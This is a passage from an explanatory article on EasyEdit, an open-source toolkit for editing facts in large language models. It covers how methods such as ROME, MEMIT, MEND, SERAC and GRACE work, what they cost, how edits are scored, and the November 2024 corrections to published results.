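# EasyEdit: an open-source toolkit for editing knowledge and behaviour in large language models

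## What EasyEdit does, where it came from and who uses it

EasyEdit is an open-source Python toolkit for knowledge editing, changing a trained language model's output about a chosen fact without retraining the model and with little effect on anything else. ZJUNLP, a language-processing group at Zhejiang University in China, released it in 2023 and still maintains it. The toolkit provides about twenty editing methods, most of them from other research groups, through one interface and scores them with the same measures. In 2025 the group added EasyEdit2, which, according to ZJUNLP's *The EasyEdit2 Project*, steers a model's behaviour at run time without changing its weights.

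### Why a trained model needs editing

A language model stores facts from its training text in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed once training stops, so a model whose training text ended in mid-2024 will keep naming Joe Biden as president of the United States. Other mistakes are present from the start because some of the training text was wrong.

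Retraining a model to change a few facts is very expensive. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples, costs less. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *EasyEdit*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, that fine-tuning still needs a good deal of computing power, tends to overfit when there are only a few examples, and may make the model lose other abilities. The change also does not always carry over to related questions.

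Prompting avoids all of this by placing the correct fact in the text that the model reads before it answers. Wang and colleagues object that models do not consistently follow prompts, that results depend on the wording and on which passages a retrieval system finds, and that only so much text fits into a prompt. The last objection is weaker now, because newer models can read far more text at a time than the paper's test model, Llama 2, which could read about 4,000 word pieces. The other two objections, and the nuisance of supplying the same correction with every question, are now probably stronger reasons for editing.

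The line between editing and its rivals is loose in any case. EasyEdit itself includes a prompting method, IKE, and several forms of fine-tuning.

### What counts as a successful edit

An edit request pairs a prompt, xₑ, with the new answer that the model should give, yₑ. Write f for the original model and f′ for the edited one. The *scope* of the edit is the set of prompts whose correct answer changes because of the new fact. An ideal edit then satisfies two conditions:

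- f′(x) is the new correct answer for every prompt x inside the scope;
- f′(x) = f(x) for every prompt x outside it.

For the edited prompt and its rewordings, the new correct answer is simply yₑ. The scope also takes in questions that depend on the new fact, and their correct answers may be something else. Four properties measure how near an edit comes to this ideal. Take a model that still names Joe Biden as president, and a request to change the answer to Donald Trump:

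| Property | Test prompt | Before the edit | Wanted after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The president of the US is? | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| Generalization | The leader of the United States is | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| Portability | Who is the US first lady? | Jill Biden | Melania Trump |
| Locality | Who is the president of France? | Emmanuel Macron | Emmanuel Macron |

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. Generalization is how often it does so when the prompt is rephrased. Portability is how often it correctly uses the new fact in questions that depend on it. Locality is the extent to which its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same.

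The France question is an easy test of locality. "Who was US president in 2022?" is harder because it falls just outside the scope and shares most of its words with the edited prompt. Portability is demanding because the request never mentions Melania Trump, so the model has to combine the new fact with one it had already learned.

Wang and colleagues used the same question in 2023, with Joe Biden as the new answer. The project has since published a notebook that changes a model's answer from Biden to Trump and back.

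The EasyEdit README, the repository's main documentation page, describes several uses besides replacing outdated facts. These include inserting facts that were not in a model's training data, such as Lionel Messi's World Cup win, and erasing private details such as a phone number. The README also covers edits that make a model less toxic, change its opinions on a topic, or correct its descriptions of images.

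### The path of one request

A user first chooses a method and a model. Wang and colleagues give the example of the method MEND and GPT-2 XL, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each pairing has a settings file, which the software loads through a component named Hparams, short for hyperparameters. The file names the model and, for methods that rewrite weights, the layers to change. For GPT-J, the setting `transformer.h.5.mlp.fc_out` selects one weight matrix in one MLP layer, and all other weights stay frozen. MLP layers are the feed-forward part of a transformer block, where many editing methods assume that facts are stored. The default layers come either from published analyses of where models store facts or from trial runs to find the layers with the highest success rates.

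The **Editor** then takes in the request and uses a function named `prepare_requests` to convert it to the format the model needs. T5 has one part that reads and another that writes, so the new answer goes to the writing part. GPT-style models continue a single text, so the Editor joins the prompt and the answer. The user can write the request the same way for either kind of model. The default limit on input length is 512 tokens (word pieces). A longer input stops the program with a graphics-card error that does not mention length, which is presumably why the README explains it.

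The MEND and SERAC methods each depend on an extra network, which the **Trainer** trains on a set of sample edits before any editing begins. Training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss, which combines the success of the edit with its effect on other answers. The Trainer saves the finished network to a file, and the user enters that file's location in the settings. ROME and most of the other methods skip this stage.

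A function called `apply_to_model` makes the edit. Each editing method has its own version, but every version takes a model, edit requests and settings, and returns the edited model. In the current code, each version also returns the original values of the weights it changed so that the software can undo the edit.

Finally, **Evaluate** runs the test prompts on the model before and after the edit and reports both sets of scores. It can measure reliability from the edit request alone, but the user has to supply rephrasings to measure generalization, and further questions with their correct answers to measure locality and portability. Without these, it reports only a score for edit success, and an edit that ruined the rest of the model could still score 100%.

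### One edit, many at once, or one after another

EasyEdit can use the same edit request in three kinds of experiment. In single editing, it makes one edit, scores it and restores the original weights before the next. In batch editing, it makes many edits in one operation and then restores the original weights. In sequential editing, it makes edits one after another, keeps them all and scores them only after the last. The `sequential_edit` setting controls whether earlier edits are kept.

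Wang and colleagues write all three as minimization problems. For one edit, the task is to find the weights θ that minimize the distance between the model's answer and the wanted one:

θ′ = arg min ‖f_θ(xₑ) − yₑ‖

Batch and sequential editing both aim to minimize the sum of these distances over all the requests, so they are formally the same problem with different numbers of facts. They differ a good deal in practice because a sequential editor handles each request without knowing what will come next, and any harm from early edits remains when later ones arrive.

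The formula also leaves out half of the definition of a successful edit, which is that unrelated answers should stay the same. A model that answered "Donald Trump" to every prompt would minimize the formula perfectly, so each method needs its own way to protect unrelated answers.

Sequential editing is the closest of the three to maintaining a model in real use, where corrections arrive over months and the earlier ones should be kept. Of the ten methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison, nine can edit sequentially and six can edit in batches, while IKE can do neither. Only GRACE can undo one edit in a sequence while keeping the others, a feature it gained in March 2024.

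### What a common interface makes possible

Researchers had published most of these methods as separate programs, each with its own models, data format and tests, so a higher success rate in one paper might have come from a better method or an easier test. With EasyEdit, a researcher can switch methods by changing the settings file while keeping the model, requests and scoring the same. Any difference in the results is then much more likely to come from the method.

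EasyEdit also makes new editing methods easier to add. According to its README, a contributor writes one function with the standard inputs and outputs and one class for the settings, then submits both. The toolkit already includes the test data and scoring code.

However, a mistake in shared code affects everyone who compares methods with it. In November 2024 the maintainers fixed computational bugs related to ROME and MEMIT, two of the most widely studied methods, and reissued a table in their survey of the field with better results. Anyone who had used the earlier code to show that a new method beat ROME or MEMIT may therefore have understated how well those two perform. The maintainers caution that results vary slightly with the version of the underlying library and the type of graphics card.

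### From first release to the 2026 upgrade

The 2023 EasyEdit paper has fourteen authors, all at Zhejiang University, beginning with Peng Wang and Ningyu Zhang. Chinese national and provincial research funds and Tencent supported the work. The official repository page, EasyEdit's *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, dates the project's launch to 25 March 2023, version 0.0.1 to 12 July and the paper to 15 August. The group had published a comparative study, *Editing Large Language Models*, in May 2023, and the toolkit adopted its grouping of the methods and its enlarged test set. The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the EasyEdit paper for the demonstration track of its 2024 conference, which is for working software.

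In October 2023, EasyEdit gained an editor for models that handle images. In January 2024, the group released KnowEdit, a benchmark it had assembled from six existing datasets. EasyEdit2 came out in April 2025. That July, the maintainers added methods and datasets for editing long passages of free text, since the earlier ones had mostly dealt with short answers.

The latest large update came on 8 July 2026 and mainly added compatibility with version 5 of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that EasyEdit uses to load models. Previously, users who wanted to edit Mistral had to install one particular release of the library by hand, and users of Llama 3 needed another. The update also made editing across several graphics cards more reliable and improved the tools for image models. It gave EasyEdit2 a single steering workflow and wider support for vLLM, a program for running models at high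 speed. The announcement also mentions new models, without naming them. The EasyEdit README still contains the outdated instruction for Mistral users to install the old release.

### Which models and methods it supports

The README's main table covers eight families of language models, with stated sizes from 1 to 65 billion parameters: T5, the GPT series (GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-Neo), LLaMA, Baichuan, ChatGLM, InternLM, Qwen and Mistral. Basic fine-tuning, IKE, MEND and KN work with all eight families, and ROME and MEMIT work with seven. Newer methods tend to support fewer families, such as UltraEdit with four and AlphaEdit with two. Comparing many methods is therefore practical on only some of the models.

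For models that take both images and text, a second table lists MiniGPT-4, BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL. It includes six methods, each available for two of the four models.

Nearly all of these methods need direct access to a model's weights, so they cannot edit a model that a company offers only as an online service. Prompting is one way round this. From August 2023, EasyEdit could also send a request to OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The user then received the name of a customized model, but not its weights.

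EasyEdit still does not support three older methods, T-Patcher, KE and CaliNet, and only partly supports a fourth, MALMEN. The maintainers attribute this to the toolkit's limited compatibility. In the first half of 2024 they expected to improve MALMEN within months, but the 2026 documentation still describes its support as partial.

### Who uses it

EasyEdit had 2,723 stars and 344 forks on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, on 26 February 2026. This is the latest dated count, and it comes from Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, a listing from an index of open-source software. Users star a project to bookmark it and fork it to make their own copy. EasyEdit had gained an average of about 80 stars a month since the group created the repository in May 2023.

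Starring a repository on GitHub takes one click and doesn't show that the person installed the software or edited a model with it. People also rarely remove their stars when they lose interest. Forks are slightly better evidence of use, though many people never touch their copy again. Download counts don't help. The Python package index holds two early packages for EasyEdit2, with 14 and 18 downloads in a month, but the installation instructions tell users to copy the code from GitHub, which those figures don't count.

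Questions and contributions are better evidence of use. By around the end of 2025, 211 people had opened 439 issues on the project's GitHub page, 291 of them labelled "question". Many of these people had presumably tried to run the code. Sixty-five people had proposed changes, and the maintainers had merged 143 of the 201 proposals. Ecosyste.ms counts 63 people who have committed code, but five of them made about 62% of the 1,433 commits. Judging by their user names, most of those five seem to have co-written the 2023 paper. The MIT licence lets anyone reuse or change the code, including commercially.

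Some outside contributors helped with EasyEdit's versions of methods they had invented. They include Tom Hartvigsen, the first author of the GRACE paper, and teams behind MELO and PMET. Damien de Mijolla proposed different training objectives for the fine-tuning baseline, and Yuxuan Zhai pointed out a problem in how the toolkit measured portability on Llama 2. In March 2025 another user added the scoring procedure from *The Mirage of Model Editing*, which questions how the field had been testing its edits.

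Other researchers have also built on EasyEdit. CLMEEval, a benchmark for editing models that write computer code, is built on it, and the International Conference on Software Engineering accepted the benchmark's paper for 2025. EasyEdit's repository also includes a script for running WikiBigEdit, a collection of 500,000 edits drawn from the public database Wikidata. On 13 July 2026 the maintainers announced that the project had won a place in the open-source incentive programme of the CCF ODTC, the China Computer Federation's committee for open-source development. These examples suggest an audience of researchers, but they don't show whether any company has offered customers a model edited with EasyEdit.

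## How the bundled methods change a model's facts

Most of EasyEdit's methods belong to one of three families. Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, calculate a change to the weights that appear to hold a fact. Meta-learning methods, such as MEND, train a second network to produce the change. Memory-based methods, such as SERAC, IKE and GRACE, leave the original weights unchanged and store the new facts outside them.

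### Where a model keeps a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is based on research into how models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and looked for the parts of the model that mattered most for the answer, "Seattle".

They ran each sentence through the model three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject, "Space Needle", which usually made the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the activations (the numbers a model computes inside its layers) from the first run at a single layer and word piece. If Seattle became likely again, those activations had carried information the answer depended on.

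Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, on the last word piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from MLP layers and little from attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

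EasyEdit users can skip the search for a layer to edit because the settings file already specifies one. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models, therefore ran ROME at the toolkit's default layer.

### ROME's rank-one update

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple non-linear function, turns the layer's input into a long vector called the key, k. The second, W, multiplies the key to give the value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the model's running state. On this view, the key identifies the subject and the value encodes the information the model retrieves about it. One matrix can store values for a huge number of subjects because training has in effect fitted W so that Wk approximates the right value for each key.

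Editing a fact then means making W return a new value, v*, for the subject's key, k*. ROME finds the two vectors separately:

- For k*, it runs the subject's name through the model after 20 short random openings and averages the resulting keys.
- For v*, it searches in up to 20 steps for a value that makes the model give the new answer. The search also penalizes changes in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that a tower stays a tower.

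Neither step changes any weights. The edit itself is one formula:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W′ is the new matrix, and v* − Wk* is the difference between the desired value and the value the layer currently returns. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k* equals v*. Of all the matrices that meet this condition, W′ has the smallest squared error on the existing keys and values. The update has rank one because it is one column multiplied by one row.

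Because nobody has a list of the keys from a model's training, Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model.

A two-dimensional layer shows how the formula works. Let W and C be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let k* = (1, 1) and v* = (3, 1). The layer currently returns (1, 1) for k*, so the gap to v* is (2, 0). C⁻¹k* is (1, 1) and the denominator is 2. The change therefore has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and W′ has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1).

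| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |

The key (1, −1) keeps its old value because it is at right angles to k*. The key (1, 0) overlaps with k*, so its value changes by half as much, even though it was not the target of the edit. Facts about other subjects can also change this way if their keys are similar to the edited subject's.

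C limits this harm by steering the change away from directions that the existing keys use heavily. If C had rows (9, 0) and (0, 1), most existing keys would lie along the first axis, and W′ would have rows (1.2, 1.8) and (0, 1). The key (1, 0) would then move only to (1.2, 0), but (0, 1), which lies in a direction few keys use, would move farther, to (1.8, 1).

ROME stores nothing besides the altered matrix, and the edited model runs the same way as before. Its edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in another city may still name it when asked for Seattle's landmark. Some edits also distort the model's description of the subject. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft had developed the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The model also sometimes relies on an earlier word piece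 of a name instead of the last, as it did with "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

### How MEMIT writes many facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method they called MEMIT. They dropped the demand that the layer return each new value exactly, and minimized the total squared error over old and new facts together. The change to a single layer becomes:

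Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the differences between their wanted and current values. C₀ serves the same purpose as C and is multiplied by a factor λ that sets how much weight the old facts get. Raising λ preserves more of the model's original behaviour, but fewer edits succeed. The group set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective, where ROME uses an exact constraint while MEMIT uses a least-squares compromise. In the two-dimensional layer, with C₀ as the identity matrix, MEMIT's formula gives an output of about (2.33, 1) for k*, two thirds of the way to (3, 1). The output for the bystander key (1, 0) changes by two thirds as much as under ROME. EasyEdit also includes EMMET, which applies ROME's objective to batches.

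MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers to keep the change to each matrix small. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it searches for the activations at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then changes layer 3 enough to close about a sixth of the gap between the current activations and those targets, and reruns the model because that change affects the later layers. Layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. In Meng and colleagues' tests, using more layers made edits more successful and disturbed other facts less.

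MEMIT shares some of ROME's limits. It needs each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and treats "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts. Editing also still damages facts about similar subjects. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J favoured the correct answer on about 74% of questions about these subjects, compared with 84% before.

### MEND's trained editor

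Fine-tuning a model on one correction starts by calculating a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to make the new answer more likely. Applying the gradient directly tends to overfit the model to that correction. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which trains small networks to turn the gradient into a better-targeted change.

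The decomposition makes the job affordable. The gradient for a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights has 100 million numbers, far too many to feed into a small network. But for a single word piece, this gradient is always a column times a row, δuᵀ. Here u is the layer's input, and δ measures how the error changes with the layer's output. MEND's network reads only these two vectors, 20,000 numbers in all, and returns adjusted versions, ũ and δ̃. The edit is then:

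W′ = W − αδ̃ũᵀ

MEND also learns the step size α during training. When an edit covers several word pieces, or a batch contains several edits, it adds up their separate changes.

Mitchell and colleagues trained the network by scoring each sample edit on a rephrased prompt, which should get the new answer, and an unrelated prompt, whose answer should not change. The network initially returns the gradient almost unchanged, so training starts from ordinary fine-tuning and improves on it.

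MEND reuses this trained network for every edit, but the network fits only the model it was trained on. The unrelated prompts used in training were random and therefore easy, and some edits changed answers that should have stayed the same. After an edit corrected a small model's answer about the president of Mexico, the model gave the same name for the vice president. Adding up separate changes also works less well as batches grow. On another small model, success fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 at once.

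Training an editor also creates more opportunities for software errors. *CounterMoral* dropped MEND after unexpectedly poor results, which it attributed to a likely error in the library it used to standardize the methods. That library was apparently EasyEdit.

### Keeping the new facts outside the weights

SERAC (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*) leaves the original model unchanged and adds three parts: a list of edit requests, a scope classifier and a small side model. For each question, the classifier estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, the side model reads that edit together with the question and answers. Otherwise the original model answers.

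If the Trump edit from the previous section were stored, a question about the leader of the United States would go to the side model, but one about the president of France would not. An edit can also be a plain description, such as a topic and the attitude the model should take towards it.

SERAC stores each edit in about 3 kilobytes, and the order in which edits are added makes no difference. The same trained parts also worked with T5 models of several sizes. However, the store can grow without limit, and SERAC uses only one edit per question, so it cannot combine two new facts.

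Most of its mistakes come from the classifier. In a fact-checking test, it was right on 99% of easy questions outside an edit's scope but only 71% of hard ones. A claim about 105,000 coronavirus deaths can be difficult to separate from one about 111,000 when the sentences are otherwise almost identical.

IKE (in-context knowledge editing) puts the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples of how to use such facts, and needs no side model. Some examples show a question that should get the new answer, and others show an unrelated question whose answer should stay the same. The examples matter because a correction alone doesn't reliably change a model's answers. When Mitchell and colleagues retrieved the right edit but left the original model to answer, success on simple questions was 49%, compared with 99% for SERAC. That model was small and old by current standards, so the gap may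 now be narrower. Wang and colleagues found IKE's main weakness, which is that the added text can also affect answers to unrelated questions.

GRACE stores its edits in a codebook at one layer of the model. Each entry holds the activations that the edited prompt produced there, a replacement that leads to the new answer, and a radius. When a later prompt produces activations within that radius of the stored ones, GRACE substitutes the replacement; otherwise the layer works normally. Deleting an entry undoes only that edit.

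The codebook protects unrelated answers very well, but a rephrased prompt often produces activations outside the radius. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of rephrasings in their test produced the new answer. They suggest the activations may not represent meaning clearly enough.

### What the edits cost

Wang and colleagues timed ten edits to LLaMA-7B with each method. The table also includes KN, a locate-then-edit method that looks for the few neurons most closely tied to a fact.

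| Method | Ten edits | Average per edit | Graphics memory | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 4.57 s | 0.5 s | 52 GB | Yes |
| MEND | 6.39 s | 0.6 s | 46 GB | Yes |
| SERAC | 8.46 s | 0.8 s | 42 GB | Yes |
| GRACE | 142.68 s | 14.3 s | 28 GB | No |
| MEMIT | 169.28 s | 16.9 s | 33 GB | No |
| ROME | 187.90 s | 18.8 s | 31 GB | No |
| KN | 425.64 s | 42.6 s | 42 GB | No |

The EasyEdit README advertises edits in "around 5 seconds" without naming a method or model. IKE and MEND took roughly that long for all ten edits, but the methods in the table average either under a second or at least 14 seconds per edit. As the time for a single edit, 5 seconds is closer to ROME's original results, which were about 2 seconds on GPT-2 XL and 4 on GPT-J. ROME's average of 18.8 seconds here may include one-off preparation, such as estimating C, spread over only ten edits.

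All three fast methods need preparation that the timings probably leave out. Wang and colleagues describe their figures as the time taken to conduct the edits, and MEND's training alone takes hours. MEND saves about 18 seconds per edit compared with ROME, so it would take roughly 2,000 edits to make up for ten hours of training. If the edits all go into one model, MEND stops working reliably long before that. Its speed is therefore most useful to researchers who make an edit, test it and undo it thousands of times.

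IKE's extra training is presumably the work of preparing a searchable collection of examples. IKE also adds computation that editing times don't include, because every later question carries a longer prompt. SERAC adds little time when the model is used. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' tests, it raised the time for a question outside the scope of any edit from 87 to 92 milliseconds. Questions within scope took only 31 milliseconds, because the side model was smaller. ROME, MEMIT and MEND add no computation when the edited model is used.

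The ranking also depends on the number of edits. For 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues measured 98 seconds for MEND, 7.4 hours for MEMIT and 12.3 hours for ROME, but MEND's edits had almost no effect at that scale. MEMIT spent 6.5 hours searching for target activations one fact at a time, and these searches could run in parallel. ROME's edits can't, because each one starts from the weights left by the previous edit. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model at lower numerical precision.

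Memory is the more immediate obstacle for many users. According to the README, editing Llama 2 7B requires a graphics card with at least 40 GB of memory, although it also lists 31 GB for ROME and 27 GB for GRACE. Editing GPT-2 XL takes only 6 to 13 GB.

### Damage that builds up over many edits

In the two-dimensional example, one edit unintentionally changed the output for the key (1, 0). A second edit could change it again, and after hundreds of edits these small errors may add up and badly damage the model. ROME's C also stays fixed, so the formula gives earlier edits no special protection from later ones. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, ROME worked well for ten edits but began to degrade at 32, while MEND declined from six.

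*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) measured how GPT-J declined over successive edits. Its answers about neighbouring subjects steadily worsened under both ROME and MEMIT. With ROME, the model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as with MEMIT, and a single edit was more likely to destabilize the whole model.

Several later additions to EasyEdit are designed to prevent this. WISE, which ZJUNLP released in June 2024, makes its edits in a copy of one MLP matrix. For each question, a routing rule uses the activations to choose between the copy and the original. WISE writes different groups of edits to different parts of the copy, then merges the parts, so that the edits overwrite one another less. Any damage stays inside the copy as long as the routing is right, so WISE, like SERAC, depends on correctly judging which questions an edit applies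 to.

AlphaEdit also changes the original weights, but only in directions that don't affect the layer's outputs for a chosen set of keys. Suppose the small layer has to preserve its output for (1, 0). A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) does this and still returns (3, 1) for k*. However, the key (1, −1), which ROME left alone, now gives (−1, −1). AlphaEdit protects only the chosen keys and others like them. Preserving two keys in different directions would make any edit to this layer impossible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and AlphaEdit relies on the preserved keys barely using many of them.

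UltraEdit, from June 2025, starts from the same two vectors as MEND but calculates the weight change with a formula, so it needs no trained editor. It rescales the vectors using running statistics updated with each round of edits, which should keep later changes from growing out of proportion. Its developers report in the EasyEdit README that it can make 20,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model in five minutes and scale to millions. That is about 15 milliseconds per edit, over a thousand times faster than ROME in Wang and colleagues' table, though the README doesn't list the hardware used.

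Most of these methods are designed for short answers about a named subject, but a paragraph of free text may have no single subject to serve as its key. To handle such text, UNKE edits a larger part of the model than one MLP matrix, while AnyEdit splits a long text into chunks and edits them in order.

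## How edits are scored and what the results show

EasyEdit's scores for reliability, generalization and portability give the percentage of tokens (word pieces) in the target answer that the edited model gets right. Locality is the percentage of tokens in the edited model's answer that match the original model's answer. In an example from EasyEdit's README, the original model answers an unrelated question with tokens 29, 234 and 334, and the edited model with 29, 234 and 333. Two of the three tokens match, so the locality score is 66.67.

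This partial credit makes an average hard to interpret. A locality of 67 could mean that a third of the answers changed completely or that every answer changed a little. A single token can also matter a great deal, as when a date changes from 1859 to 1852. Because locality compares the two models with each other, a wrong answer that stays the same scores 100.

Portability is an average over several kinds of question. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the ZJUNLP paper that introduced the KnowEdit benchmark, used three kinds: questions that call the subject by another name, questions that need a further step of reasoning, and questions that reverse the relation. For example, an edit that changes who a person's spouse is should also change the answer when the model is asked who the new spouse is married to.

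### The first results on Llama 2

Wang and colleagues tested the toolkit's methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using a set of short factual questions called ZsRE. The rephrased questions in ZsRE come from translating each original into another language and back.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L (fine-tuning) | 56.94 | 52.02 | 51.03 | 96.32 |
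| SERAC | 99.49 | 99.13 | 57.82 | 100.00 |
| IKE | 100.00 | 99.98 | 67.56 | 69.19 |
| MEND | 94.24 | 90.27 | 56.95 | 97.04 |
| ROME | 92.45 | 87.04 | 57.47 | 99.63 |
| MEMIT | 92.94 | 85.97 | 60.64 | 99.49 |
| GRACE | 99.22 | 0.43 | 56.87 | 100.00 |

Most methods reliably produce the new answer, but each has a weakness. IKE always gives the new answer to the edited prompt but changes almost a third of the tokens in unrelated answers. GRACE fails when the prompt is rephrased, and no method reaches 68 on portability.

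The portability scores probably overstate how well most methods propagate an edit. GRACE's stored edit hardly ever applies to a rephrasing, so it should apply even less often to a question that depends on the new fact. Its score of 56.87 is therefore probably close to what the original model would get through partial credit. If so, MEND, SERAC and ROME add at most a point. Wang and colleagues seem to read the numbers the same way, since they write that SERAC "completely fails to propagate the edited knowledge" despite its 57.82. Only IKE, which puts the fact in the prompt, scores well above GRACE.

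### Whether editing beats fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues concluded from this test that editing beats traditional fine-tuning on reliability and generalization. They based this on a comparison with FT-L, a fine-tuning baseline from the ROME paper that trains a single MLP layer and limits how far each weight can move.

FT-L also has an unusual training objective. If the answer is "Donald Trump", ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to predict "Donald" after the question, then "Trump" after the question and "Donald". FT-L uses only the prediction at the end of the question and raises the probability of both words at that position, so it doesn't train the model to produce them in order.

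EasyEdit added FT-M in March 2024 after a user raised the problem. FT-M trains the same layer in the ordinary way and calculates the error only on the answer. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on the ZsRE part of KnowEdit. Their "edit success" score combines reliability and generalization.

| Method | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 53.93 | 45.64 | 73.42 |
| FT-M | 99.98 | 60.31 | 89.78 |
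| ROME | 96.77 | 52.63 | 53.67 |
| MEND | 96.74 | 60.41 | 92.79 |

FT-M beats ROME on all three measures here. On KnowEdit's other three factual datasets, it also beats ROME on every measure that Zhang and colleagues report except fluency, but MEND disturbs other answers less than FT-M does on most of these datasets. The original claim therefore holds against FT-L but not against fine-tuning in general. Zhang and colleagues rank FT-M first overall.

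### KnowEdit and the two locality scores

KnowEdit's datasets cover different kinds of edit:

| Dataset | What the edit does | Test edits | ROME's edit success | FT-M's edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | Adds facts entered in Wikidata after July 2022 | 1,266 | 97.18 | 100.00 |
| ZsRE | Changes the answer to a factual question | 1,230 | 96.77 | 99.98 |
| WikiBio | Replaces false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3 | 1,392 | 96.08 | 100.00 |
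| WikiData counterfact | Inserts false facts about well-known subjects | 885 | 98.57 | 100.00 |
| ConvSent | Changes the model's attitude to a topic | 800 | 45.79 | 46.10 |
| Sanitation | Makes the model answer "I don't know" about private details | 80 | 85.00 | 75.00 |

Changing attitudes and erasing facts was much harder than changing an answer. No method scored above 63 on ConvSent, which tests changes in attitude. On Sanitation, which tests erasing facts, SERAC, MEND and FT-L scored zero. ROME scored 85, but its locality was only 50.

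Wang and colleagues report a locality of 99.63 for ROME on ZsRE, while Zhang and colleagues report 53.67. Neither group explains the gap, but the most likely cause is a change in the test questions. The original ZsRE test took its unrelated questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches on many topics. Zhang and colleagues collected new ones, and their definition of locality includes other facts about the edited subject.

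If an edit changes the name of the photographer Grete Stern's husband, a question about her birthplace is a harder test of whether other facts were left intact than a question about when a London clock tower was built. ROME uses only the subject's name to find where to edit, so the model retrieves the altered value for every later question about Stern.

The other methods' scores fit this explanation. MEMIT also uses the subject as its key, and its locality fell from 99.49 to 48.32. SERAC's fell from 100 to 30.23, presumably because its classifier treated questions about the same subject as within the edit's scope. MEND lost only about four points. Zhang and colleagues also used the chat version of Llama 2, which may explain a little of the difference.

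### The corrections of November 2024

Part of the gap was once a software error. On 9 November 2024 the maintainers fixed a bug in the KnowEdit results that a user had reported in issue 390 on GitHub. Ten days later came the reissued results table, which reflects the ROME and MEMIT fixes and improvements to AdaLoRA, another form of fine-tuning (issue 427). A copy of EasyEdit's README from June 2024 preserves the old figures for ROME:

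| Dataset | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | 85.08 → 97.18 | 37.45 → 55.25 | 66.20 → 54.77 |
| ZsRE | 96.57 → 96.77 | 52.20 → 52.63 | 27.14 → 53.67 |
| WikiBio | 95.05 → 96.08 | not tested | 46.96 → 62.74 |
| WikiData counterfact | 83.21 → 98.57 | 38.69 → 55.92 | 65.40 → 51.97 |

The maintainers describe the new results as better, and edit success and portability did improve. Locality improved on two datasets but fell by more than ten points on the other two, perhaps because edits that succeed more often also disturb more unrelated knowledge.

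On WikiData recent, a new method with a score of 92% would have scored higher than the old ROME but lower than the corrected one. AdaLoRA's score changed more on that dataset, from 65.61 to 100. Scores for MEND and FT-L also changed, although the announcement doesn't mention them. Comparisons from before November 2024 that used KnowEdit or this code for ROME and MEMIT need to be rerun before anyone relies on the ranking.

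When the GitHub user asimokby (2024) asked about the changes, the maintainers apologized, recommended the updated results and promised to notify researchers who use EasyEdit. The ROME and MEMIT scores in the README's older ZsRE table are the same now as in June 2024. The README doesn't indicate whether anyone reran that test with the corrected code.

### Teacher forcing and the scores under free generation

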